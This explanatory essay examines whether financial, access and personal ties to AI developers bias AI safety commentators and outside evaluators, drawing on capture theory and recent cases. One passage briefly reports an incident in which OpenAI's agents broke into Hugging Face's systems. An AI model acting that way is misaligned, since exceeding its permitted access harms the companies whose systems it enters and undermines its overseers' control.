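# Do ties to AI companies bias AI safety commentators, and how could capture be tested?

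## What does it mean to call a commentator captured?

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, through accident or misuse, and how to prevent it. A few companies, called frontier developers (developers, for short), train the most capable systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Testing a model properly takes skill, money and often the developer's permission, so outsiders who want to know whether a model is safe mostly rely on other people's judgement. The people they rely on are commentators: newsletter writers, podcasters, journalists, academics, forum writers, advocates, and the staff of outside evaluators, which are organisations that test a developer's models or safety practices without belonging to it.

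Many commentators get something from the developers they assess, such as money, early access to a model, an interview, or the prospect of a job. Critics say this dependence biases what commentators write, and in 2025 and 2026 some critics publicly accused specific people of this bias. The usual word for such commentators is "captured". Economists and political scientists developed the idea of capture to describe government agencies, and it needs some alteration to fit a newsletter writer.

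### From regulators to writers

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He was disputing the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. An industry can ask the state for cash, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. Stigler thought industries usually prefer barriers to cash, because newcomers would take a share of any subsidy. He gave the example of trucks, which by the early 1930s were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

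Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though the phrase is now associated with it. The phrase now means steering public rules or regulators toward an industry's interest and away from the public's. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket criticizes Stigler's "as a rule" as an overclaim, and later scholars have set stricter criteria for capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) uses a definition that requires the industry to intend the result and act to bring it about, and the regulation to turn away from the public interest repeatedly.

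Kwak then shows how hard that definition is to satisfy, even in a case that looks easy. For two decades before the 2008 financial crisis, American bank regulators mostly gave banks what they wanted. But a bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was bad at the time, and the deregulators had plausible arguments, such as the claim that freer markets would make credit cheaper. Perhaps the regulators simply believed these arguments, and Kwak is interested in why they did.

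Kwak describes cultural capture, which is influence that works through shared identity, status and social contact, without payment or threat. A regulator trusts people who seem to belong to her own group, picks up the views of people she admires, and avoids hurting people she meets often. In one of the laboratory experiments Kwak draws on, players in a bargaining game offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random.

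Kwak uses writers to illustrate the pull of relationships. In March 2010 he attended a briefing for bloggers at the US Treasury. Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger who had been to a similar meeting the previous November, wrote that he left more sympathetic to the officials and had therefore been "corrupted, a little". Kwak notes that the only material benefit offered was cookies.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz (2017), in *Toward a taxonomy of media capture*, applies the term to the press "by analogy". The media are supposed to watch governments and companies on society's behalf, so a government or company that gains a hold over them has done something like what a bank does when it captures its regulator. Stiglitz sorts the means into ownership, financial incentives, censorship and cognitive capture, in which reporters slowly adopt the views of the people they cover. Two of his observations apply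 with little change to people who write about AI. Reporters may soften a story because an adverse one could lose them access that their competitors keep. And a reporter who shares a mistaken consensus suffers almost no harm for it, whereas one who dissents alone and turns out wrong loses her reputation. Moving reporters to a new beat every few years would weaken their ties to the people they cover, but it would also sacrifice the expertise needed to spot problems.

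Groups other than companies can also be captors. Stiglitz mentions philanthropies that want to advance a cause, and outlets that grow by telling one segment of the public what it already believes. Anya Schiffrin's *Government and corporations hinder journalists with ‘media capture’* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2017) describes foundations that pay for reporting on subjects they care about and may get coverage that reflects their interests. Kwak mentions that some critics call the US Environmental Protection Agency a captive of environmental groups. The reason to worry about commentators who depend on AI developers also applies to those who depend on a safety-minded funder or an alarmed readership.

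*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) takes a more optimistic view of the press, describing journalists as "structurally independent" of AI companies and so able to find harms that the companies' own researchers might not report. AI companies don't employ these journalists, but Stiglitz's point about access still applies, because a reporter can still need a company's staff to answer questions.

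The analogy with regulators is imperfect, because a regulator issues binding decisions and has a legal duty to the public, while a commentator only writes and speaks. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "regulatory capture" for cases where an industry co-opts regulation and puts private welfare above public welfare. The definition includes an indirect version, in which companies influence academics, journalists or private auditors, but only if those people go on to move policy in a harmful direction. By that standard, a columnist who wrote too leniently about a developer for ten years would not be part of any capture if no lawmaker ever read her, even though her readers would have a fair complaint.

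Capture of a commentator needs its own term, reputational capture, which means a lasting shift in her assessments caused by dependence on developers for access, standing or audience. Capture of a regulator is judged against the public interest, on which people disagree, while reputational capture is judged against what the evidence available to the commentator supported when she wrote.

### Tie, conflict of interest, bias, capture

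People arguing about commentators often confuse four separate claims, which an invented case helps to distinguish. Joan Pell writes a weekly newsletter on AI safety. One developer lets her use each new model five days before release, so her reviews appear on launch day, when most of her new subscribers sign up.

The early access is a *tie*, meaning a relationship through which a developer, its staff or its investors give a commentator something of value. A contract, an email or Pell's own statement would prove that the tie exists, but would not be evidence about the quality of her reviews.

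A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a tie could sway a judgement, whether or not it does. The previews give Pell no reason to slant her review of a history of nineteenth-century computing, but they do give her a reason to slant her review of the safety report that the developer published with its model, because she might lose the next preview if her verdict is harsh. She has this conflict even if she is scrupulously honest and doesn't soften a word.

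*Bias* is a systematic shift in a person's assessments away from what the evidence available to them supports. Pell would be biased if, over two years, she called a given rate of failed safety tests "reassuring" when it came from her developer and "worrying" when it came from anyone else, with nothing in the tests to justify the difference. A single generous review wouldn't show bias, because it might be a slip or might be right. Nor would later harm from a model she had praised, just as the 2008 crash doesn't settle whether the bank regulators had judged badly beforehand.

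Bias also has causes other than ties. Pell may have been an optimist about technology since childhood, or her subscribers may cancel when she is pessimistic about anything. Calling her *captured* attributes her bias to one cause. It means that her dependence on the developer has permanently shifted her assessments, and that she would have judged differently without the previews. Because this is a claim about what would have happened if she had never been invited, it takes far more evidence to support than a list of her ties.

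The developer may also have invited Pell because it had read her first fifty issues and noticed how mild they were. To an outsider this would look just like capture, but the previews wouldn't have changed her views. It would be a selection effect, in which the pattern arises because developers favour people who already agree with them. A former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described this effect among academics, where companies can back "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Readers may still get a slanted picture, because only the mild writers get scoops. But the remedy would be to change whom developers invite, and the accusation that Pell had sold out would be false.

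The four claims also aren't successive stages of capture, because a commentator can be badly biased without any ties, or accurate despite having a dozen.

### What interviews and news articles can show

Researchers have tried in two studies to map how AI companies exert influence, and people on all sides could easily overstate the findings.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks in the United States, the European Union and Britain, and none of those approached then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each of them a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI. These are the channels that came up most often:

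| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and remedies get discussed) | 15 |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, dinners) | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting what outsiders learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Half of these channels run through people who comment or through the prestige attached to expertise, so the worry about commentators is reasonable. The interviewees said academics could be influenced by company money and by access to computing power that university laboratories lack. For the media, they mentioned sponsored content and jointly hosted events, though two of them said some outlets are "super anti-tech". One analyst said auditors of AI systems attend the same events as the people they audit, much as Kwak would predict.

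The numbers count interviews in which someone thought a channel was important. They don't measure how many academics are captured, and "7 of 17" is not the share of AI journalism that is slanted. The sample wasn't random, and the table of channels may have influenced people's answers. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy. They also named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve, which makes it hard to say when a policy has departed from the public interest. The study provides a list of plausible channels from well-placed people, some of whom had seen them operate.

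*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) starts from documents instead. It sorts capture into 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, bribery and "ethics washing" (posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it). The team built this taxonomy from earlier literature and ten months of weekly expert discussion, then refined it by applying it to 100 news articles, where they found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Twenty-five articles came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing stories about capture, and 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits.

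The results depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The labels also required a good deal of judgement. Two annotators read each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles out of 100 and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, so other annotators using the same codebook might well get different totals. Birhane and colleagues say that they don't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their taxonomy is a useful checklist of things to look for, but it can't show that a company's sponsorship of a conference changed what any speaker there thought.

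### Danger played down, danger played up

So far Pell's supposed fault has been mildness. Many people make the opposite accusation, that commentators serve the developers by exaggerating the danger.

The economist Bruce Yandle named this argument "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking sinful. Bootleggers liked the bans because closed shops sent them customers. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, applies the idea to AI safety. In its account, the safety advocates are the Baptists, many of them undoubtedly sincere, and the large developers are the bootleggers. Strict rules impose costs that a big company can absorb and a start-up can't, and public fear of AI makes it respectable to ask for such rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers rushing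 to protect the public will seek expertise from the companies they mean to restrain.

Experts disagree about how well this fits. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI governance who say "regulatory capture" mean Stigler's version, in which incumbents back strict rules to keep rivals out. Yet most of the experts they interviewed feared weak rules or none, and only three mentioned the use of policy to hold back competitors. One of the three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another said developers had no reason to build such barriers before they had a commercial success to defend, though that argument was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. A former congressional staffer suggested a motive between wanting strict rules and wanting weak ones: a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that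 its competitors have to spend money catching up.

Even if the bootlegger story is right about who gains, it doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder reading of Stigler, in which a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than small ones, but that doesn't make warnings about untested drugs industry propaganda. Likewise, a warning or reassurance about AI may be correct even if it suits a large developer.

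Together, the two accusations make capture hard to test. If Pell writes that the new model is fairly safe, one critic says she is protecting her access. If she writes that it is dangerous enough to need a licensing law, another says she is helping the developer shut out its rivals. A theory that counts both reviews as confirmation can't be proven wrong, so it shows nothing about Pell. Anyone testing for capture must therefore state in advance which conclusion would serve the developer.

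A prediction of which claims would serve a developer's interests has to name the developer, the kind of claim and the period, and someone has to write it down before reading the reviews. A developer may welcome talk of catastrophic risk from AI in general while legislators are debating licences, and still dislike a claim that a product it has just launched is unsafe. A smaller company whose models anyone can download might lose from both.

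## Which ties do AI safety commentators have to developers?

Joan Pell, the invented newsletter writer, has a simple tie to one company, which shows her its models early and could stop at any time. Real ties are often harder to trace. Money may pass through a charity before it reaches a newsroom, the donor may be an early investor in the company, and some close ties involve no money. To judge how much a tie could matter, a reader needs to know what the commentator gets, who could take it away, and whether outsiders can see the tie.

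| Tie | What the commentator gets | Who can withdraw it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A sale price, then a salary and a budget | The developer | The sale, but rarely the contract |
| Grants and sponsorship | Cash or free use of AI products | The developer or sponsor, usually by not renewing | Usually the grant, though not always beside the article |
| Content deals | Readers reached through a chatbot, use of its software | Either side, when the contract allows | The deal, but not always its terms |
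| Gifts from a developer's investors or staff | Cash, often through a charity | The donor or the charity | Often, but only by tracing several steps |
| Early access and interviews | Models, information, famous guests | The developer | Interviews, and previews that someone mentions |
| Friendship and family | Affection, trust, a shared home | The people involved | Only what they choose to tell |
| Jobs | A past salary or the hope of a future one | The developer, for future jobs | Past jobs, but not hopes or applications |
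| Readers who work at developers | Subscriptions and standing | Each reader | Very little |

### Ownership

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI announced it had bought TBPN, a live talk show about technology and business that John Coogan and Jordi Hays host for three hours every weekday. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Kyle Paoletta, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents*, puts it at more than $100 million.

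In a message to staff about OpenAI's purchase of the tech talk show TBPN, Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, promised that the show would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions, and wrote that the agreement explicitly protected this (OpenAI, 2026). She also wrote that the show would sit in OpenAI's strategy department, under Chris Lehane, its global affairs chief, and that she looked forward to using the team's marketing talent outside the show. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

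The promise covers guests, programming and editorial decisions, but OpenAI now employs the hosts, who are also supposed to help with its marketing even though they may need to criticize it on air. OpenAI's announcement doesn't quote the protective clause, so a viewer can't tell what would happen if the company broke it. None of this means the show has become softer. But Hays and Coogan are no longer outside commentators, and someone who comes across a clip on YouTube may not realize that.

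Investors own shows too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Paoletta says has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups, produces *The a16z Show*. The tie is obvious to viewers who know that "a16z" is the firm's nickname.

### Grants, sponsors and content deals

OpenAI also gives money to newsrooms it doesn't own. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, puts the total at $25 million in cash to American newsrooms over the last few years, not counting some large one-off gifts. By Tofel's account, this makes OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, well ahead of Microsoft and Google. Anthropic had not begun funding newsrooms when Tofel wrote in October 2026.

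Much of the money goes through intermediaries. Tofel names the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, and says that both are occasional consulting clients of his. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI promised Lenfest's AI fellowship programme another $10 million in September 2026, half in cash and half in credit for OpenAI's products. OpenAI is the only funder of this round. A few days later, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, with local journalism as one of three priorities. Those grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI tools or none.

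Most of these newsrooms don't routinely judge AI safety. A local paper that uses a grant to make council minutes searchable has a conflict of interest when it reports on OpenAI or on a law that OpenAI opposes, but not when it reports on the council.

Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, doesn't want newsrooms to refuse OpenAI's grants, because he has often seen editors stay independent of their funders. He worries that the grants matter to a struggling newsroom but hardly at all to OpenAI, which he says spent about as much on a single Manhattan congressional primary as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest. OpenAI could stop giving at any time, as Facebook did, and as Google largely did after it met growing support for regulation. Tofel suspects that OpenAI sees the grants as marketing that might also weaken support for regulation. He cites no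 internal documents, so this is an informed guess about motive.

He also wants newsrooms that build AI tools with this money to tell readers where it originally came from. A note thanking Lenfest would be accurate, but few readers would learn from it that the money was OpenAI's.

In a content deal, a publisher lets a developer use its journalism. OpenAI (2025) announced a partnership with the publisher of the Guardian. Under the deal, ChatGPT users get extended summaries of Guardian reporting, with attribution and links, and the Guardian adopts OpenAI's business software. The Guardian's reporters didn't agree to the deal individually, but they now cover a company that supplies their employer with software and distributes their work.

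The Atlantic also has a deal with OpenAI, and in autumn 2026 it had a public quarrel over *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast hosted by its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson. *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* (Tani, 2026) reported that the show had caused friction at the magazine. Staff complain that Thompson's bookings, including Altman, undercut the newsroom's own efforts, in a passage reproduced in *The Atlantic’s CEO enters his influencer era* (Owens, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter described particular friction between Thompson and the editor, Jeffrey Goldberg. The complaint was about who gets the guests, and nobody in that passage accuses Thompson of going easy on Altman.

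The podcast *The Most Interesting Thing in AI* has a sponsor, but apparently not an AI developer. Its feed credits the show to Atlantic Re:think, the magazine's branded-content studio, and links to a "sponsored" section of the website. A podcast directory's copy of the show notes names the consultancy PwC as the partner. Separately, the magazine has a contract with OpenAI, which Thompson discussed in the Channels with Peter Kafka episode *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*.

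Owens sees no real conflict in the arrangement because Thompson has no say over the newsroom and the podcast's sponsorship money goes back to the company. In Long Lead's *Running on AI*, Thompson says he has "no idea" what the magazine will publish on a given day, and that Goldberg never has to worry about being told to flatter a business partner. This is a good answer to the concern that Thompson might pressure reporters, but it doesn't address his own interviews. When he interviews Altman, he has a conflict of interest because he runs a company that does business with Altman's. One could only learn whether this has ever influenced his questions by listening to the interviews.

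### Donors who also own shares

Some funders of independent scrutiny of AI developers were also early investors in Anthropic. When the company announced its first big funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as a participant. Both are large donors to AI safety work. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

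According to the anonymous newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings, but SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. Neither fact settles whether SaferAI is biased, because Anthropic might deserve first place, and its score might still be too generous after the cuts.

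The newsletter's figures need checking against the organisations' own accounts. It gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. It also describes a pledge of $37.8 billion as roughly seven times that sum, but the pledge is more than a hundred times as large.

A safety group's grant income can fall suddenly. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies whether safety methods work, reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, while spending $2.9 million. The tax filing doesn't show which donors stopped giving or why. The drop isn't necessarily a punishment, since a group that books a multi-year grant all at once can show the same pattern. Still, anyone running such a group knows that its survival depends on a few donors.

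Donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, who hold shares in Anthropic, can cancel their own grants, but Anthropic can't. These donors may have conflicting interests. As shareholders they benefit if people trust Anthropic, but because they worry about AI they may prefer to fund people who sound the alarm. Critics therefore cite the same money as evidence of bias toward Anthropic and of bias toward alarm.

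The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms for several months. Its backers include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about the dangers of AI. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI then complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned, helped fund the reporter's fellowship, and NBC added a disclosure.

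According to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated about who had funded the story rather than about the reporting. Tarbell's director said that fellows and their newsrooms have total autonomy, and that OpenAI was attacking the reporting instead of answering it. Readers were entitled to know about the funding, but the story could still be right in every detail. Tani adds that other Tarbell fellows had written pieces favourable to AI and pieces critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked a media ethics specialist about the arrangement, but the specialist declined to give an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

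Tarbell now plans to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027, according to Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The first grant, of $480,000, goes to *Machine Gods*, a podcast that the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with the American public broadcaster NPR. NPR's "Power and Influence" desk gets another $250,000. The podcast has an indirect funding link to an early Anthropic investor, through Coefficient Giving and Tarbell. But he may have no influence over it, because Coefficient Giving is only one of Tarbell's backers and two organisations stand between him and the hosts.

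People at Anthropic may soon become bigger donors than its early investors. In January 2026 its seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates at up to $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation and reported ownership stakes. The pledge names no recipients. The founders have long-standing links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good and funds much AI safety research, so it would be natural for some of the money to go to groups that assess Anthropic.

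Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, which would make it easier for founders and staff to turn shares into donations. It would also let them end their financial stake in the company. A donor who has sold all her shares no longer profits when an evaluator praises Anthropic, though she may still feel loyal to her old colleagues. Tofel is much less worried about gifts from individuals than about gifts from companies, because there will be many individuals, wanting different things. His argument is about newsrooms, and it is weaker for AI safety groups if most of the new donors come from one company and one social circle.

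The United Nations has also faced questions about donors. In September 2026, its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which falls well short of admitting bias.

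In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the brief treats the break-in mainly as a failure to align a model, when it should have treated it as a failure of corporate oversight. They also criticize the panel's "structural opacity". If they are right, the brief was both alarming about AI and lenient toward OpenAI. Whether their criticism is correct depends on the facts of the incident, regardless of any contact between panel members and donors.

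### A map of the evaluators

Joe Bak-Coleman has tried to draw many of these links in one picture. He was responding to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, about how evaluators should work when embedded inside AI companies. The forum wants developers to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asks whether the forum's own members would qualify.

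He published an interactive map of connections between AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, and the evaluators, then a simpler version that also shows billionaires. He sees the same pattern throughout, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He makes exceptions for a few members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

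Bak-Coleman writes in a footnote that he used AI "extensively" to help put the map together, because he was busy applying for jobs, and he asks readers to report mistakes. He also says the map is far from exhaustive. Readers can trace each connection to a primary source, and they should do so before repeating it, given how he made the map.

Even an error-free map of these ties would leave important questions open, such as whether a grant pays for one workshop or half the payroll, how long ago a former employee left, and whether they still hold shares. Some of this information is public. Transluce, for example, publishes the shares of its funding that come from different sources. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that his point is about the structure and how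 it looks to the public.

Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR, which measures what advanced AI models can do. Under METR's policy, staff write down every potential conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining that the AI companies were BP and Shell and that the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures". Many people would trust such evaluators less, which is a serious problem for a group whose usefulness depends on trust. But this only shows how readers would react, and finding out whether METR or anyone else had slanted a result would require examining the results, which the map isn't meant to do.

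### Ties without payment

METR also shows why cutting financial ties isn't enough. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it has sought donors outside the usual network, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, so that it doesn't depend on any single source. But it still needs OpenAI and Anthropic to let it test models before release, and no law requires them to. A developer unhappy with a harsh report could leave METR out next time, and the public wouldn't easily find out. Developers' contracts with evaluators may also limit what the evaluators publish.

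Interviews work similarly for podcasters and journalists. The complaints at The Atlantic make sense only because Altman's time is scarce and he decides who gets it. The public sees the interviews he gives but very few of the requests he turns down.

Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, has the most carefully documented personal tie. His partner began work as a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025, and they became engaged in February 2026. Newton says in Platformer's *Ethics policy* that his partner found the job independently and that Anthropic didn't know about the relationship when his partner applied. The couple live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances. Newton's partner doesn't give him confidential information or act as a source.

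Every new subscriber gets a link to this statement by email. Newton also opens his column *What was Hard Fork?* (Newton, 2026) with a short version, which says that the column mentions AI and that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The column is about the end of one podcast and the start of another, so he evidently doesn't limit the disclosure to pieces about Anthropic.

Anthropic could withdraw a commentator's early access to a model, but it can't withdraw Newton's relationship with his partner, even though it could end the partner's job. If the relationship influences Newton, it more likely does so in the way James Kwak described among bank regulators, who avoided hurting people they saw often. Newton discloses the relationship, so readers know that such an influence is possible, but they have to judge his columns themselves.

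Family ties also connect funders to developers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but criticizes the lack of a formal mechanism to prevent such influence.

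Karnofsky moved from a funder to a developer, while Page Hedley moved in the opposite direction. Hedley was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, held posts at a Georgetown University research centre and the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, and now runs Guidelight, one of the evaluators on Bak-Coleman's map. His employment history alone doesn't show whether his time at OpenAI left him with friends there, a grudge, or a good understanding of how the company makes decisions.

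A hoped-for job is more worrying in one respect, because the developer can still refuse it. It is also much harder to see, since biographies list only the jobs people have held. Hays described TBPN's sale as a move "from commentary to real impact", and at least one other commentator has very probably wanted to make the same move. But wanting it doesn't prove bias, and outsiders have no reliable way to know who wants it.

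Finally, commentators depend on their audiences, which can include developers' staff. When Simo told OpenAI's staff about TBPN, she said that many of them already watched and relied on it. A newsletter gains influence when researchers at the big companies read it, and it may also gain paying subscribers and tips. No executive controls this tie, since each reader can leave at any time. Pell could count the company email addresses on her subscriber list, but her other readers couldn't, and she might not know about staff who subscribe from private accounts.

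### The ties nobody reports

Almost everything known about these ties comes from company announcements, personal disclosures, or reporters' investigations. Nobody has measured how common hidden ties are among AI commentators.

Research on advertising gives some idea of how large the undisclosed share of paid ties can be. *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, by Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler, estimates that about 95% of sponsored posts about brands on Twitter carried no disclosure. The share had to be estimated because undisclosed advertisements have no label to count. People who promote products also have different habits and rules from journalists or evaluators, so it would be wrong to assume that 95% of the ties in AI commentary are secret. The study is still relevant because it suggests that people who are paid for posts often don't mention it, even where regulators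 expect them to.

A list of known ties is unfair to the people on it because it leaves out those who don't disclose theirs. Newton would be on the list because he tells every subscriber about his fiancé, while a writer who shares a house with three developer employees and never mentions it would seem to have no ties. A researcher comparing "tied" with "untied" commentators would put that writer in the wrong group, and enough such mistakes would make a real difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

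## How could a tie change what someone says?

Even with a complete list of ties, a researcher would need some idea of how a tie could alter a review. For example, a reviewer might have a contract that forbids certain statements, or a friendship that only makes them awkward to write. Most of the ways a tie could alter a review require no dishonesty, and one doesn't require anyone to change their mind. They also leave different evidence, so a test that would detect one could miss another.

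### Contracts

Some of the best-informed commentators on AI safety used to work for a developer. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, possibly worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman said the provision embarrassed him and that OpenAI had never taken back any such shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

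Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said so publicly in July 2024. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the routine use of such clauses conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing them. He said the company wouldn't enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns and that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic, answered that his agreement had very clearly forbidden him to mention it, though the company had since released him.

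Between the two episodes, current and former AI company staff published an open letter. In the passage that Computer Weekly reproduces, they argue that staff should stay free to take concerns to the public until there is an anonymous process for raising them with the board, regulators and an independent body. They accept that staff should use that process first once it exists.

A secret contractual ban on criticism is hard to detect because it produces only silence, and people who leave a company stay silent for many reasons. The ban also makes praise less informative. If four former employees praise a company and none criticizes it, a reader learns little when their contracts permit only praise. The best evidence of a ban is the contract itself, and the next best would be a run of criticism from the same people soon after the company released them from it.

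Outside evaluators also sign contracts with AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take trade secrets to a rival. Another person told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require the information a company most wants to protect, which leads to arguments and redactions.

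Both companies disputed parts of this, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that firms new to the work must let it check and approve their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators may disclose any large cuts. The sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

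Later agreements are firmer evidence than anonymous accounts of the bargaining. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started getting employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

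Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

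OpenAI made its own agreements in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

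A contract can shape a report by limiting what an evaluator sees, as well as what it can publish. An evaluator could publish everything it saw and still have missed important files because it had no access to them. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

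### Fear of losing access

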